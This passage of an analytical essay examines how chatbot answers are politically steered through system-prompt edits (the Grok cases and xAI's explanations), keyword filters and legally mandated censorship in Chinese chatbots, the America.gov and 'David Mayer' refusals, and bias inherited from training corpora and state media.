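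Both edits matched what Musk wanted or believed. The first protected him from criticism, and the second promoted a claim about South Africa that he had repeated for years and had touched on again the day before. This makes a random prank unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against xAI than it looks. An employee trying to please Musk would have written much the same lines, and one trying to make him look ridiculous might have too. Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions, which shows that a chatbot can drift towards its owner's views without any edit.

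Grok's answers are also far from a complete match for Musk's views. Platformer notes that Grok often contradicted him, including on immigration and transgender issues. As late as November 2026, Landymore (2026) reported in *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* that the chatbot was criticising its owner on his own social network. If Musk has been trying to stop Grok from embarrassing him, he has had little success.

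The second edit came on 14 May, eighty days after Babuschkin's assurance that the system was working. One unapproved edit in the owner's favour is easy to believe, but two, with no known unapproved edit against him, are harder to attribute to unconnected individuals. Pressure from above would explain the pattern, but so would employees who knew what he liked. A company with poor controls will also have repeated accidents whether or not it is honest about them, so the recurrence is better evidence of poor controls than of a false excuse.

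xAI named nobody in either case, and no report shows that it disciplined anyone. I would expect an honest company to be cautious here too; employers rarely discuss disciplinary matters, and a named engineer would have faced harassment.

 xAI could still have said, without a name, whether the person kept their job. The one detail it did give, in February, was that the employee came from OpenAI, a rival with which Musk was openly feuding. That detail moved the blame outside the company's culture without giving anyone a fact to check.

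In February, xAI's only remedy was to delete the line. By April, something close to its effect had returned, and Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump under a prompt that xAI said was unchanged. This could have an innocent explanation, such as extra training in caution about named people. But xAI was now tolerating roughly the result that Babuschkin had called "obviously not in line with our values", which is the hardest fact to reconcile with the February excuse. Willison noted that Babuschkin later deleted the post about leaving the prompts unprotected.

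After May, xAI went further and published the prompts. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) still credited it with releasing them regularly, but the updates later stopped. The monitoring was less convincing, since the update behind the July posts stayed live for 16 hours. xAI did then quote the lines it blamed, which it had never done for the May edit. In its safety framework of December 2025, xAI (2025) says that it watches Grok's public replies on X and responds rapidly to risks. The framework lists benchmark results and staff surveys among the things the company may publish, but not system prompts. Outsiders cannot tell whether the promised check on prompt edits exists.

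### How far the statement alone should move anyone

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little a bare statement is worth. Suppose that, before the vendor says anything, an observer thinks it equally likely that the editor acted alone and that management wanted the edit. If the editor acted alone, the vendor will almost certainly say so, with a probability of, say, 0.95. If management wanted the edit, the vendor still has every reason to call it unauthorised, so let that probability be 0.70. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance that the excuse is true:

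(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70) = 0.475 ÷ 0.825 ≈ 58%

The vendor's statement raises the observer's estimate only from 50% to 58%, because a vendor with something to hide would probably make it too.

Now suppose an independent auditor checks the edit log and finds that one person made the change without approval. Let the probability of this finding be 0.90 if the excuse is true and 0.05 if it is false. Starting from 58%, the same formula gives a probability of about 96% that the excuse is true, with nearly all the evidence coming from the log.

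The figure of 0.05 may be too low, which would favor the vendor. A log records whose account made the change, but not whether someone told that person to make it. In a company where the owner can give orders informally, an edit that management wanted might fairly often look like one person's independent act. If the probability of that is 0.30, the same log raises the observer's probability for the vendor's explanation to only about 80%. An auditor would therefore also want to read messages from around the time of the edit and interview the person who made it.

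Withholding the logs is also evidence against a vendor's explanation, but weak evidence, because many honest companies keep such records private. Suppose a vendor would withhold the log with probability 0.60 if its explanation were true and 0.95 if it were false. Withholding it then lowers an observer's probability that the explanation is true from 58% to about 46%. With these invented numbers, that is roughly the probability for a case like xAI's before the other tests are applied.

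A second use of the same excuse deserves less weight than the first. A vendor that got through one scandal by blaming an employee has learned that this works, so it is more likely to give the same excuse when it is false. If that probability rises from 0.70 to 0.90, the statement raises a 50% prior to only 51%.

### What changes if the excuse is true

If xAI's account is accurate, somebody still steered Grok deliberately. The May editor wanted a particular political topic in the replies, even if not in replies about baseball. The February editor may have thought the criticism of Musk and Trump was unfair, but telling Grok to ignore every source that makes a certain accusation, whatever its evidence, does more than correct an error. On xAI's account, the intent in both cases was the editor's, and the complaint against xAI is that its access controls let one person change what Grok told the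 public without a second person's approval.

How serious that fault is depends on what managers knew. In February it looks like negligence, since a careful vendor would have required a second approval for changes to a prompt that reaches every user. By May xAI had already seen this kind of edit go live. If its managers recognised that it could happen again and left the gap open, they were reckless. Babuschkin's remark that the system was working points to negligence instead, because it suggests that he saw February as a success for openness and not as a warning about access. The reference in May to an existing review process also suggests that xAI had some safeguard, if a poor one.

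HuffPost Greece's *Η xAI εκπαίδευσε το Grok του Μασκ με υλικό σεξουαλικής βίας* relays Washington Post reporting that xAI's safety team had only a few people in the months after Musk left his government role in 2025. Such a small team makes poor safeguards more plausible. This supports the claim that a lone employee could have made the edits, though it doesn't make the company look any better.

### Whether a rogue employee's act is the company's

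Employers are often liable for what their employees do, even when they forbade it. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company*, an English case of 1862, a bus driver blocked a rival's bus and caused an accident. The company had told its drivers not to obstruct other buses, but it still had to pay because the driver was doing his job and acting for the company's benefit. On this view, a vendor that employs people to write prompts and profits from the chatbot should answer for bad prompts as well as good ones. The rule also gives the vendor a reason to supervise its staff, which it would lose if it could easily excuse itself by blaming an employee.

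An employee's motive can limit the rule. An auditor at the British supermarket chain Morrisons, who had a grudge over a disciplinary matter, put the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. The UK Supreme Court held in 2020 that Morrisons was not liable, because the auditor was pursuing a personal vendetta and not the company's business. The February editor, who by Babuschkin's account thought the change would help, resembles the bus driver. The May editor would also resemble the bus driver if they wanted to please Musk, since they would have been trying to serve the company, however badly, but would resemble the auditor if they wanted to humiliate it. xAI has never disclosed the May editor's motive.

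However, this kind of liability doesn't show that the company intended the result. The bus company had to pay for the accident, but nobody concluded that it intended one. A defender of xAI can accept that the company is fully responsible for compensation, apologies and repairs, and still say that an act against company policy is not the company's aim. This is a good reply to the charge of deliberate steering, because that charge is about aims.

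American criminal law doesn't always accept the defence that an employee acted without authorisation. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a federal appeals court upheld the company's conviction over a purchasing agent's threat to boycott a supplier, although the threat was against company policy and managers had told the agent not to take part in the boycott. Under the Model Penal Code, by contrast, a corporation is guilty of most serious offences only if its board, or a manager senior enough to represent its policy, authorised, ordered, carried out or recklessly tolerated the act.

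The Code's approach fits the ordinary meaning of "the company steered its chatbot" better than the Hilton rule does, because it doesn't attribute every junior engineer's politics to the vendor but still holds managers responsible for problems they choose to ignore. Under the Code, an unapproved edit by a junior employee in February would not count as xAI's own steering. The same edit in May might, if senior people knew that the gap was still open and accepted it.

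The word "unauthorized" doesn't rule out an owner or senior executive. If one of them had ordered an edit at 3:15 in the morning without the usual review, they would have broken the company's written policy, and xAI's May statement would be true word for word. But xAI could no longer argue that a rogue act doesn't reflect the company's aims, because the person responsible would be one of the people who decide those aims.

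## Keyword filters and scripted refusals

Unlike a system prompt, which changes what the model writes, a filter blocks either the question before it reaches the model or the answer before it reaches the user.

The simplest kind of filter is a word list, which acts on any text that contains a listed phrase. The list that cut "job losses" from the invented minimum-wage answer would have missed "redundancies", and it would also have deleted a sentence explaining that job losses were unlikely. A classifier is better at catching paraphrases. It scores how likely each text is to fall under a forbidden topic, and the filter acts on any score above a threshold that an engineer has set.

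Even an accurate classifier mostly blocks permitted text if forbidden text is rare. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 answers break a vendor's rule, and that the classifier catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of the rest. It blocks 95 answers that break the rule and 999 that don't, so about nine in ten blocks are mistakes. One odd refusal is therefore poor evidence of what anyone wanted to suppress.

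### What a filter looks like from outside

Most chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it. A filter that checks the text along the way may find a match only after the user has read half the answer, and the browser then removes the text. An answer that appears and then vanishes is the clearest outward sign of a filter, since a model can't delete text it has already produced.

Identical wording across different questions is a weaker sign. It suggests that software is pasting in a stock sentence, but training can also teach a model to produce one. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) studied R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek whose weights anyone can download. When asked about Tiananmen Square, a downloaded copy apologises and describes itself as an assistant that gives "helpful and harmless responses", even though no filter is involved.

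Asking again can also mislead, because getting an answer on the second try doesn't show that there is no filter. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) tested five Chinese chatbots by asking each sensitive question five times. When a service blocked a question at the input, it nearly always blocked it on every attempt. But of the 349 questions that triggered a block on the answer, only 29 did so on all five attempts. The model words its answer differently each time, and the filter blocks the answer only if it contains forbidden material.

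Running the model without the vendor's software is a much better test, because it removes the filters but leaves any refusals trained into the weights. This only works with models that people can download, which is one reason researchers have studied DeepSeek so closely.

### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's model

Ablove and colleagues worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to choose 80 questions, which they asked in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, for a total of 240. For each attempt in March 2025, they recorded what the screen showed and decrypted the traffic between the browser and the company's server, so they could compare what the model wrote with what stayed on the user's screen.

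DeepSeek's service blocked 88 of the 240 questions at least once. Of its 230 blocks in total, 62% came after the answer had begun to arrive. In those cases, the user's computer had received text nearly as long as a normal reply, on average, before the browser removed it. In the traffic, blocked replies end with the code "content_filter" instead of the usual "stop". "Who is the leader of China?" was among the most reliably blocked questions, because any sensible answer contains the name Xi Jinping.

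When DeepSeek's app blocks a question at the input, it shows no warning. Users can distinguish the block from a refusal by the model only by inspecting the network traffic.

The downloadable versions lack these filters, as Ablove and colleagues note, but these versions still don't answer everything. Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and that several American models did not treat as unsafe. About 97% of the censored replies were stock statements favourable to Beijing rather than refusals. For example, R1 said that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times. It left its reasoning section empty when it gave these statements. On a new set of 30 questions in each of 96 sensitive categories, R1 censored every question in 66 categories.

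R1 censored nearly all of the same prompts in Chinese, compared with 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. The downloaded copy had no keyword filter, so the rates probably differed because DeepSeek's training covered some languages more thoroughly than others.

DeepSeek's V3, the model behind the service that Ablove and colleagues tested, was far more open when Naseh and colleagues ran it on Microsoft's cloud. It gave stock statements in response to 13% of the prompts that R1 had censored and refused only 0.5% outright. The two teams asked different questions, so these figures can't simply be subtracted from the app's 88 in 240 to measure the filter's effect. The decrypted traffic is better evidence of what the filter removes, because it lets us compare the model's text with what appeared on the user's screen for the same answer.

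The API that DeepSeek sells to developers falls in between. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) used it to ask R1 for comments on 646 topics taken from articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. Twelve requests produced an error message or a blank. In another 72 cases, R1's visible reasoning discussed the topic, but the final answer contained none of the topic's keywords. None of 20 comparison topics, such as the Maui wildfires, produced either result. The keyword count is a crude measure, because it would treat an answer that paraphrased everything as omitting the topic. It also can't show whether training or some hidden step on DeepSeek's server removed the topic.

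### Whose steering is a legally required filter?

Chinese companies filter partly to comply with regulation. The Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to "uphold the core socialist values" and to avoid content that may harm national security. Ablove and colleagues cite reports that, a month before the measures took effect, the authorities ordered two services to close for failing to meet legal requirements.

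China's cybersecurity standards committee set numerical requirements for the duty in February 2024, in TC260-003. A vendor should keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords covering 17 kinds of risk, ranging from subversion of state power to discrimination by age or occupation. It also needs at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has continued this scheme since 1 November 2025. The standard is formally only recommended, but vendors have good reason to follow it because they need regulators' acceptance before they can offer a chatbot to the public.

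The second group of questions covers China's political system, history and heroes, among other subjects, so a vendor can't pass by refusing everything about China. The model has to give an acceptable answer. That gives vendors a strong incentive to train models to produce approved statements, which R1 often does.

DeepSeek's removal of answers is deliberate even when the law compels it, because removing them is how the company obeys the rule. A defender could say that the steering is the state's, and that the slant is a side effect of the company's wish to stay in business, like a scar that a surgeon foresees but doesn't set out to cause. But the missing answers are closer to the incision, which the surgeon does intend. Legal compulsion bears on how much to blame the company. A shop assistant who hands over the till at gunpoint also acts deliberately, and nobody thinks badly of the assistant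 for it.

The law also doesn't fully explain the blocking. Under the same law, Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 of the 240 questions at least once, Kimi 117, Qwen 62 and ByteDance's Doubao only 14. These counts leave out refusals that the models learned in training, so Doubao may not answer more freely than the others, but the differences do show that vendors have some choice in how they comply. It also seems unlikely that any regulator wanted a chatbot to withhold the name of China's leader, so that block looks like the work of a nervous company filtering too broadly.

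DeepSeek has even more discretion abroad. The Interim Measures exempt services that are not offered to the public in mainland China, yet Ablove and colleagues found blocking in their main tests, which they ran from the United States, and the same kinds of blocking from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. One worldwide service is cheaper to run than two, and Beijing might object to an unfiltered foreign version despite the exemption. Still, for a user in the United States, the company's decision to apply the filter matters at least as much as the law, and "deliberate steering" is a fair description of that decision.

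### America.gov: a human act at an unknown layer

On 29 September 2026 President Trump launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions from about 29,000 government websites. The White House's National Design Studio built it, the General Services Administration (GSA) runs it, and Gemini and Grok supply the answers, according to *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026).

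The America.gov chatbot contradicted the president almost at once, telling the Associated Press that official sources did not show enough fraud to change the 2020 result and that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that the answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. Asked about the election again, the chatbot replied that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same response about Trump's impeachments and felony convictions.

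The chatbot soon began refusing questions about benefits too. The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies* describes a user who asked how many people would lose Medicaid and other services because of Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill. On Tuesday the chatbot cited a Congressional Budget Office estimate that 10.4 million people would lose health insurance by 2034. On Wednesday it replied, "I do not provide political commentary or estimates of how legislation will change Medicaid".

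Nobody outside the government knows which layer produced these refusals. Their wording suggests it wasn't a simple filter, because it changed to suit the question. The chatbot told a user who asked about deaths from foreign-aid cuts that it doesn't estimate "deaths from legislation", and told one who asked about 2020 that political commentary includes election results. A new line in the system prompt would produce this variation, and so would a classifier that passed sensitive questions to a model instructed to decline them.

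The change might also have had an innocent cause. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports several possibilities from David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office. The questions may be close to the limit of what the model treats as too political, so that whether it answers or refuses is a matter of chance. That limit may also differ between Gemini and Grok. The site also stores some answers for up to two hours and reuses them.

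Wednesday's results do look partly random. At about 9:15 that morning, the chatbot refused to tell Lotz who won the 2020 election, while it told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. The New Republic reports that it refused to say whether Trump had inherited the worst inflation in history, but an AFP story published by NDTV, *US Government's New AI Chatbot Pulls Back From Debunking Trump*, quotes a direct answer to much the same question that day.

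The New Republic lists five questions that the chatbot answered on Tuesday and refused on Wednesday. If each of the ten replies had been a coin toss, the probability of that pattern would be (1/2)^10, or about 1 in 1,000. The evidence against chance is weaker than that, because the magazine chose those questions after seeing the replies change, and with thousands of people trying the site, someone was likely to find such a set.

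Chance explains the order of events less well. Several news organisations got straight answers at the launch. The reported refusals came later, on many subjects, and shared a formula about politics. If the chatbot had been refusing at random from the start, some of the first reporters should have got refusals too. Stored answers could repeat one accidental refusal to everybody who asked the same question, but they wouldn't spread it to separate questions about Medicaid, foreign aid and Obama's birthplace. They could also keep old answers in circulation for a while after an edit, which would help explain the mixture of answers and refusals, but only if somebody had made an edit.

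By far the most likely cause is that someone decided to stop the chatbot embarrassing its owner, whatever layer they used to do it. That would explain why the refusals began within hours of the embarrassment and covered the same subjects. A switch from one model to the other is a better innocent explanation. Heavy traffic on launch day might have moved users automatically to whichever model was more cautious, and nothing published rules this out.

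It is less clear who that person was. Fortune blamed the White House in its headline on the Associated Press story, and The New Republic blamed Trump in its own headline, though The New Republic's article says only that someone at the GSA appears to have changed the chatbot. AFP considered it unclear whether the administration had changed anything. The GSA did not immediately answer Lotz's questions about the site's guardrails. The White House told reporters that America.gov "will continue to be updated" to provide accurate and reliable information. That statement neither admits nor denies an edit, and it poorly describes a change that replaced a budget office's figure with a refusal.

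The evidence that someone blocked these questions is also stronger than the evidence of why. A site for passports and benefits has good reason to avoid politics, and a cautious official might have blocked political questions in general without wanting to protect anyone. Reporters repeated the questions that had embarrassed Trump, so their results can't show whether the chatbot would also have refused questions with answers he liked. Somebody could have tested this by asking who won in 2024, or whether the same bill cut taxes. If the chatbot answered those and refused the others, the case for deliberate steering would be very strong.

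Even without that test, "political commentary" is a poor description of the answers that disappeared. Obama's birthplace is a matter of record, and people might well ask a government website about changes to Medicaid. A wish to avoid contradicting the president is therefore a more plausible explanation than a rule about the site's scope. But Lotz was getting the original answers again by the time her story appeared on Wednesday. If someone restored them on purpose, the plan to protect Trump either wasn't pursued seriously or was soon dropped.

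### The name ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". Its answers stopped when they reached the name, and an error message replaced them. Some people suspected that David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, had arranged to be erased from the chatbot. He told the Guardian that he had made no such request. In early December, OpenAI explained that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and ChatGPT began to write it again.

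A filter almost certainly blocked the name "David Mayer". A model that had learned to avoid a subject would give an evasive answer or decline politely, not stop partway through a name. But nobody has found a political reason for the block, and OpenAI did not explain which David Mayer, if any, the tool was meant to block.

Other blocked names suggest that the tool was meant to avoid defamation claims. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to a sexual harassment case. Turley often criticises Democrats on television, so a critic who knew only that his name was blocked could have accused OpenAI of silencing a conservative. OpenAI didn't publish the list, so the tool's purpose remains an inference, but defamation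 risk explains the names better than any political motive does.

The two American cases show that which layer is responsible and whether there is a political aim are separate questions. Outsiders could identify the layer in the "David Mayer" case with some confidence, but had no sign of a political aim. They couldn't identify the layer in the America.gov case, although they had good reason to suspect an aim.

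### Whether a filter is always deliberate

Filters attract the charge of steering because they look like the one layer that can't produce a slant by accident, whereas a training corpus can lean without anyone noticing. This is roughly true of word lists, where a person either typed each entry or set up the tool that added it. It is less true of classifiers, because engineers choose examples of forbidden text and a threshold, and the classifier then blocks answers that none of them imagined.

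In either case, a company can choose to block something without choosing to favour a side. It might block every question about candidates because it fears giving wrong answers before an election. Voters may reasonably complain that it has deliberately withheld information, but it has not backed anyone. Looking at what the filter lets through helps reveal the company's aim. If it blocks criticism of one party but allows the same criticism of its rival, the difference is hard to explain by caution.

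A rule can apply to everyone and still help one side. A chatbot that refuses to name the winner of any election treats all candidates alike, but after 2020 the refusal mainly helps Trump, who denies having lost. An official who adopted the rule out of caution, aware of this effect, would have favoured Trump knowingly but not purposely. One who adopted it to help him would have been steering, even if the rule's wording was neutral.

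The rule's wording would be the same in both cases, so the best evidence of its aim would be the request that led to the rule and the date of that request.

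## Bias inherited from the training corpus

A base model can pick up a political lean without anyone writing a system prompt or filter rule. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights so that the word that actually comes next at each point in a passage becomes slightly more probable. Over trillions of words, the model comes to reproduce the proportions of the text, including how often each opinion appears.

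Suppose that 70% of the passages in a corpus that open with "A higher minimum wage" go on to praise the idea and 30% go on to criticise it. If the model gives praise a probability of q, its average error on these passages is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The error is smallest when q is 0.7. A model that treated the two sides equally would predict the text less well, so training pushes it away from balance. The finished chatbot can also exaggerate the lean. If it always picked the most probable continuation, a 70% majority in the corpus would become praise in every answer. Choosing words partly at random, as chatbots do, reduces this effect.

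A base model also learns what different kinds of author tend to write, so the opinions in its output vary with the text it is continuing. It will continue a trade union's leaflet with praise for the wage rise and an employers' newsletter with warnings about jobs. A user's plain question gives no hint of an author, so the answer will be closer to the overall mix of views in the training corpus.

### Changing the text to see what happens

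This line of research began with Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They further trained copies of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning material from news sites, and the same from Reddit. They scored each copy on the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives an economic and a social score from −10 (left or liberal) to 10 (right or conservative). Because RoBERTa can't write long answers, the researchers had it fill the gap in "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose".

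Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. In the most striking case, training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most other shifts were small. Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 on average, compared with 0.64 for news text.

Because the copies differed only in the added text, the experiment shows that training text can cause a lean. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a current chatbot. Both models are tiny by today's standards, and they were trained on the partisan text in a block at the end, whereas a real corpus mixes partisan pages with everything else.

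### Comparing real corpora with real answers

Nobody outside the large companies can inspect the corpora behind ChatGPT or Claude. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, therefore studied three models whose developers have published their training text: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They drew random samples of about 175,000 to 474,000 documents from each pretraining corpus and had language models label every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about one document in twenty was labelled left- or right-leaning. In every corpus, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones, with ratios ranging from 1.66 to 2.55 to one.

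The labels come from models that may themselves be biased. In a test on news articles that people had already labelled, the models correctly identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger than the reported one. A separate count, based on the known politics of news outlets instead of the labels, showed an imbalance in the same direction in the three corpora where the team could do it.

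Ceron and colleagues next measured how strongly the documents supported or opposed eight policies, such as a larger welfare state and tighter limits on migration. They then asked the models about 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, collecting 2,160 answers to each under varied wordings. The models' positions had an average correlation of 0.88 with those in the documents, where 1 is a perfect match. The first version of the study, from September 2025, reported 0.90.

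These correlations measure only whether the policies that the corpus favours most are also the ones that the model favours most. The correlation would be the same if the model were twice as partisan as its corpus on every policy, or if it were a fixed distance to the right of it. Each correlation is also based on only eight points, and the one for Pythia, 0.66, isn't statistically significant.

The similarity between the corpora is a bigger problem. Their positions on the eight policies correlate at 0.96 on average, so Falcon's answers would probably match OLMo's corpus about as well as its own. The study therefore can't show that each model's answers reflect its particular corpus. A common cause could explain the match, such as the prevailing opinions of people who write in English online, who may also resemble the people who rate chatbots' answers. OLMo 3 already matched its corpus at about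 0.91 as a base model, before any post-training, which counts against the raters being the only source. But Ceron and colleagues call even this link "associative rather than causal", and nobody retrained OLMo on a rebalanced corpus to see whether its answers changed.

### What survives instruction tuning

If pretraining causes a lean, the lean should be present in the base model and remain after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, tested this without asking the models for opinions. They measured how well ten models, five base models and the tuned version of each, could predict texts by different parties. Their main measure was perplexity. For a text t of L tokens (words or pieces of words) to which the model gives probability P(t), it is

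perplexity = 2^(−(1/L) log₂ P(t))

A perplexity of 20 means the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, equal to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. On speeches from the European Parliament, the largest base model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 17.7 for the social democrats, 17.8 for the main centre-right group, 21.0 for the Greens and 21.7 for members outside any group. So the model predicted speeches from the two big traditional groups best, and did worse on the smaller ones on both sides of the political spectrum.

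Party manifestos in ten languages showed a similar pattern. Lerner and Yvon ranked five families of parties in each language by how predictable their manifestos were to each model, from 0 (least) to 4 (most). If no family were consistently more predictable than another, each would average 2. Social democrats averaged between 3.0 and 3.3, depending on the model, and conservatives between 2.4 and 3.1. Nationalist and radical-right parties averaged between 0.4 and 0.8.

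Across the groups in the European Parliament, a base model's perplexities correlated at about 0.99 with those of its instruction-tuned version. Lerner and Yvon conclude that these models' political unfairness comes from pretraining and that tuning hardly affects it.

That conclusion is sound for the kind of unfairness they measured, which has practical consequences because the models also tended to translate the less predictable groups' speeches worse. It applies less easily to opinions. Perplexity measures how familiar a text is to a model, and a model can argue against a familiar speech. Large parties also produce more text, much of it in the standard phrases of government. Training could reverse a chatbot's answer on the minimum wage and leave the perplexity of every party's speeches almost unchanged.

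Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, came closer to a causal test by swapping the tuning data. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and tuned each on its own instruction data and on the other's, three times each with different random settings. They scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did, which suggests that the biases came more from the base model than from the instruction data. On a measure of how cleanly the models fall into groups, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no grouping, sorting them by base scored 0.104 and sorting by instruction data scored 0.028. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned showed the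 same pattern.

Both scores are close to zero, so the base model explains the biases better than the tuning data does, but not well. T5 and OLMo also differ in design as well as in training corpus, so "pretraining" here covers more than the corpus. The biases are also not political. Few people try to train a chatbot's preference for one description of a medical treatment over another in or out, whereas vendors put real effort into how it handles abortion or immigration. Itzhak and colleagues make it more plausible that a political lean can survive tuning, but repeating their swap with political biases would give far better evidence.

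### Who chooses the text

Nobody in these studies set out to give a model a view on welfare or migration, but people did choose the training text. Most developers start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of more than 300 billion web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that the archive omits pages behind a login, including much of social media. Developers generally use versions filtered to remove duplicates, pornography and hate forums.

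Website owners do some of the selecting themselves. A site can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) checked which news outlets blocked OpenAI's crawler this way. Among outlets that a media-rating site considers politically neutral, 58% blocked it, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. Outlets with a good record on facts also blocked it far more often than outlets with a poor one. In FineWeb, a popular filtered version of Common Crawl, the share of text from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose by about 12% between 2020 and 2025, although Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that blocking caused the rise.

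These publishers were mostly protecting their work from unpaid use, and few were probably thinking about the politics of chatbots. A vendor can undo some of the effect by paying for licenses. The Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde, among others, block other companies' AI crawlers but allow OpenAI's because of licensing deals. Choosing which newspapers to pay is a kind of editorial decision, even if a business team makes it.

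Engineers also decide what counts as good text. For FineWeb-Edu, a smaller collection drawn from FineWeb, they had a language model grade half a million snippets for educational value, trained a program that needs less computation to imitate the grades, and kept what scored at least 3 out of 5. The instruction concerned education, but if a grader gives higher scores to the style of universities and public agencies, it may also favour the opinions common there. Engineers can also give some text more weight in training. The last 10% of OLMo 3's pretraining computation went to a smaller and more heavily filtered collection, so those documents had more influence than their number alone would give them.

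Developers produce some of the training text by having an existing model write lessons or rephrase web pages. A bias in that model can pass to the new model trained on this text, and the engineers may never read the passages that contain it.

Although teams make many choices when building a corpus, the samples that Ceron and colleagues studied all leaned the same way on each of the eight policies. The teams' choices affected only the strength of the lean. If every team that gathers English web text ends up with a similar lean, the lean is poor evidence that any one of them wanted it.

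### When choosing text is steering

Scholars often treat bias from training data as unintended. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, for instance, contrasts the biases that models inherit from society through their training data with deliberate interventions such as state-mandated censorship. This distinction holds when developers train on the web more or less as they find it, but not when they choose sources for the conclusions they contain.

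TildeOpen, a base model for 34 European languages from the Latvian company Tilde, is a borderline case between inherited bias and deliberate steering. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis et al., 2026) describes how the developers removed Russian propaganda from the training data in two steps. They first dropped blocklisted websites, including Russian state outlets under EU sanctions. Then they sorted the remaining Russian documents into 200 topics and deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which made up about 5% of all the Russian text.

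Bergmanis and colleagues call the first step a legal obligation and defend the second at length. Russian law punishes public opposition to the war in Ukraine with up to 15 years in prison, so the Russian-language web is one-sided on the war. A model trained on it would learn the result of state censorship as though it were public opinion. They admit that the filter may remove social and cultural nuance, and that they haven't tested the model for political bias.

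The second step is deliberate, and it targets a viewpoint. Whether it favours a side depends on the comparison: Tilde pushed its model away from Moscow's position relative to the web as it stands, but removed a distortion relative to what Russians might write if they could write freely. The second comparison is fairer, since page counts are a poor measure of opinion when some people would be jailed for writing what they think. But the filter was blunt. Deleting whole topics also removes the work of exiled journalists and Russian critics of the war, whose absence was the complaint. It's reasonable to call this steering, though the motive was good and the disclosure unusually full.

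Most filters are harder to judge because their stated purpose has nothing to do with politics. Suppose a team finds that its quality filter removes twice as many right-leaning pages as left-leaning ones, but keeps the filter because it improves the model's scores on science exams. As with a neutrally worded refusal rule, this is steering only if the team kept the filter because it liked the slant. Readers couldn't tell that from the published description of the corpus, but they might be able to tell from the alternatives the team tested and rejected.

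A vendor can get one particular answer more easily and predictably by adding a line to the system prompt, but a vendor that wanted to hide its aim might still prefer to use the training corpus.

### State media in the training text

Governments were publishing their own views on the web long before chatbots existed. In *State media control influences large language models*, a series of studies published in *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects language models in the case of China. They collected more than 700,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, then searched CulturaX, an open training corpus, for documents that shared long passages with them. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention certain leaders and political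 institutions, the share reached 24%.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest came from other websites that carried the same wording, so a blocklist of official outlets would miss most of the matching documents.

To test the effect of such text, the team trained Llama 2, whose original training data included little Chinese, further on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and ordinary Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original in almost 80% of comparisons when the question was in Chinese. The other two sets also raised the figure, but by less. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model's output described China as a democracy, whereas the original model's output had described it as an autocratic country.

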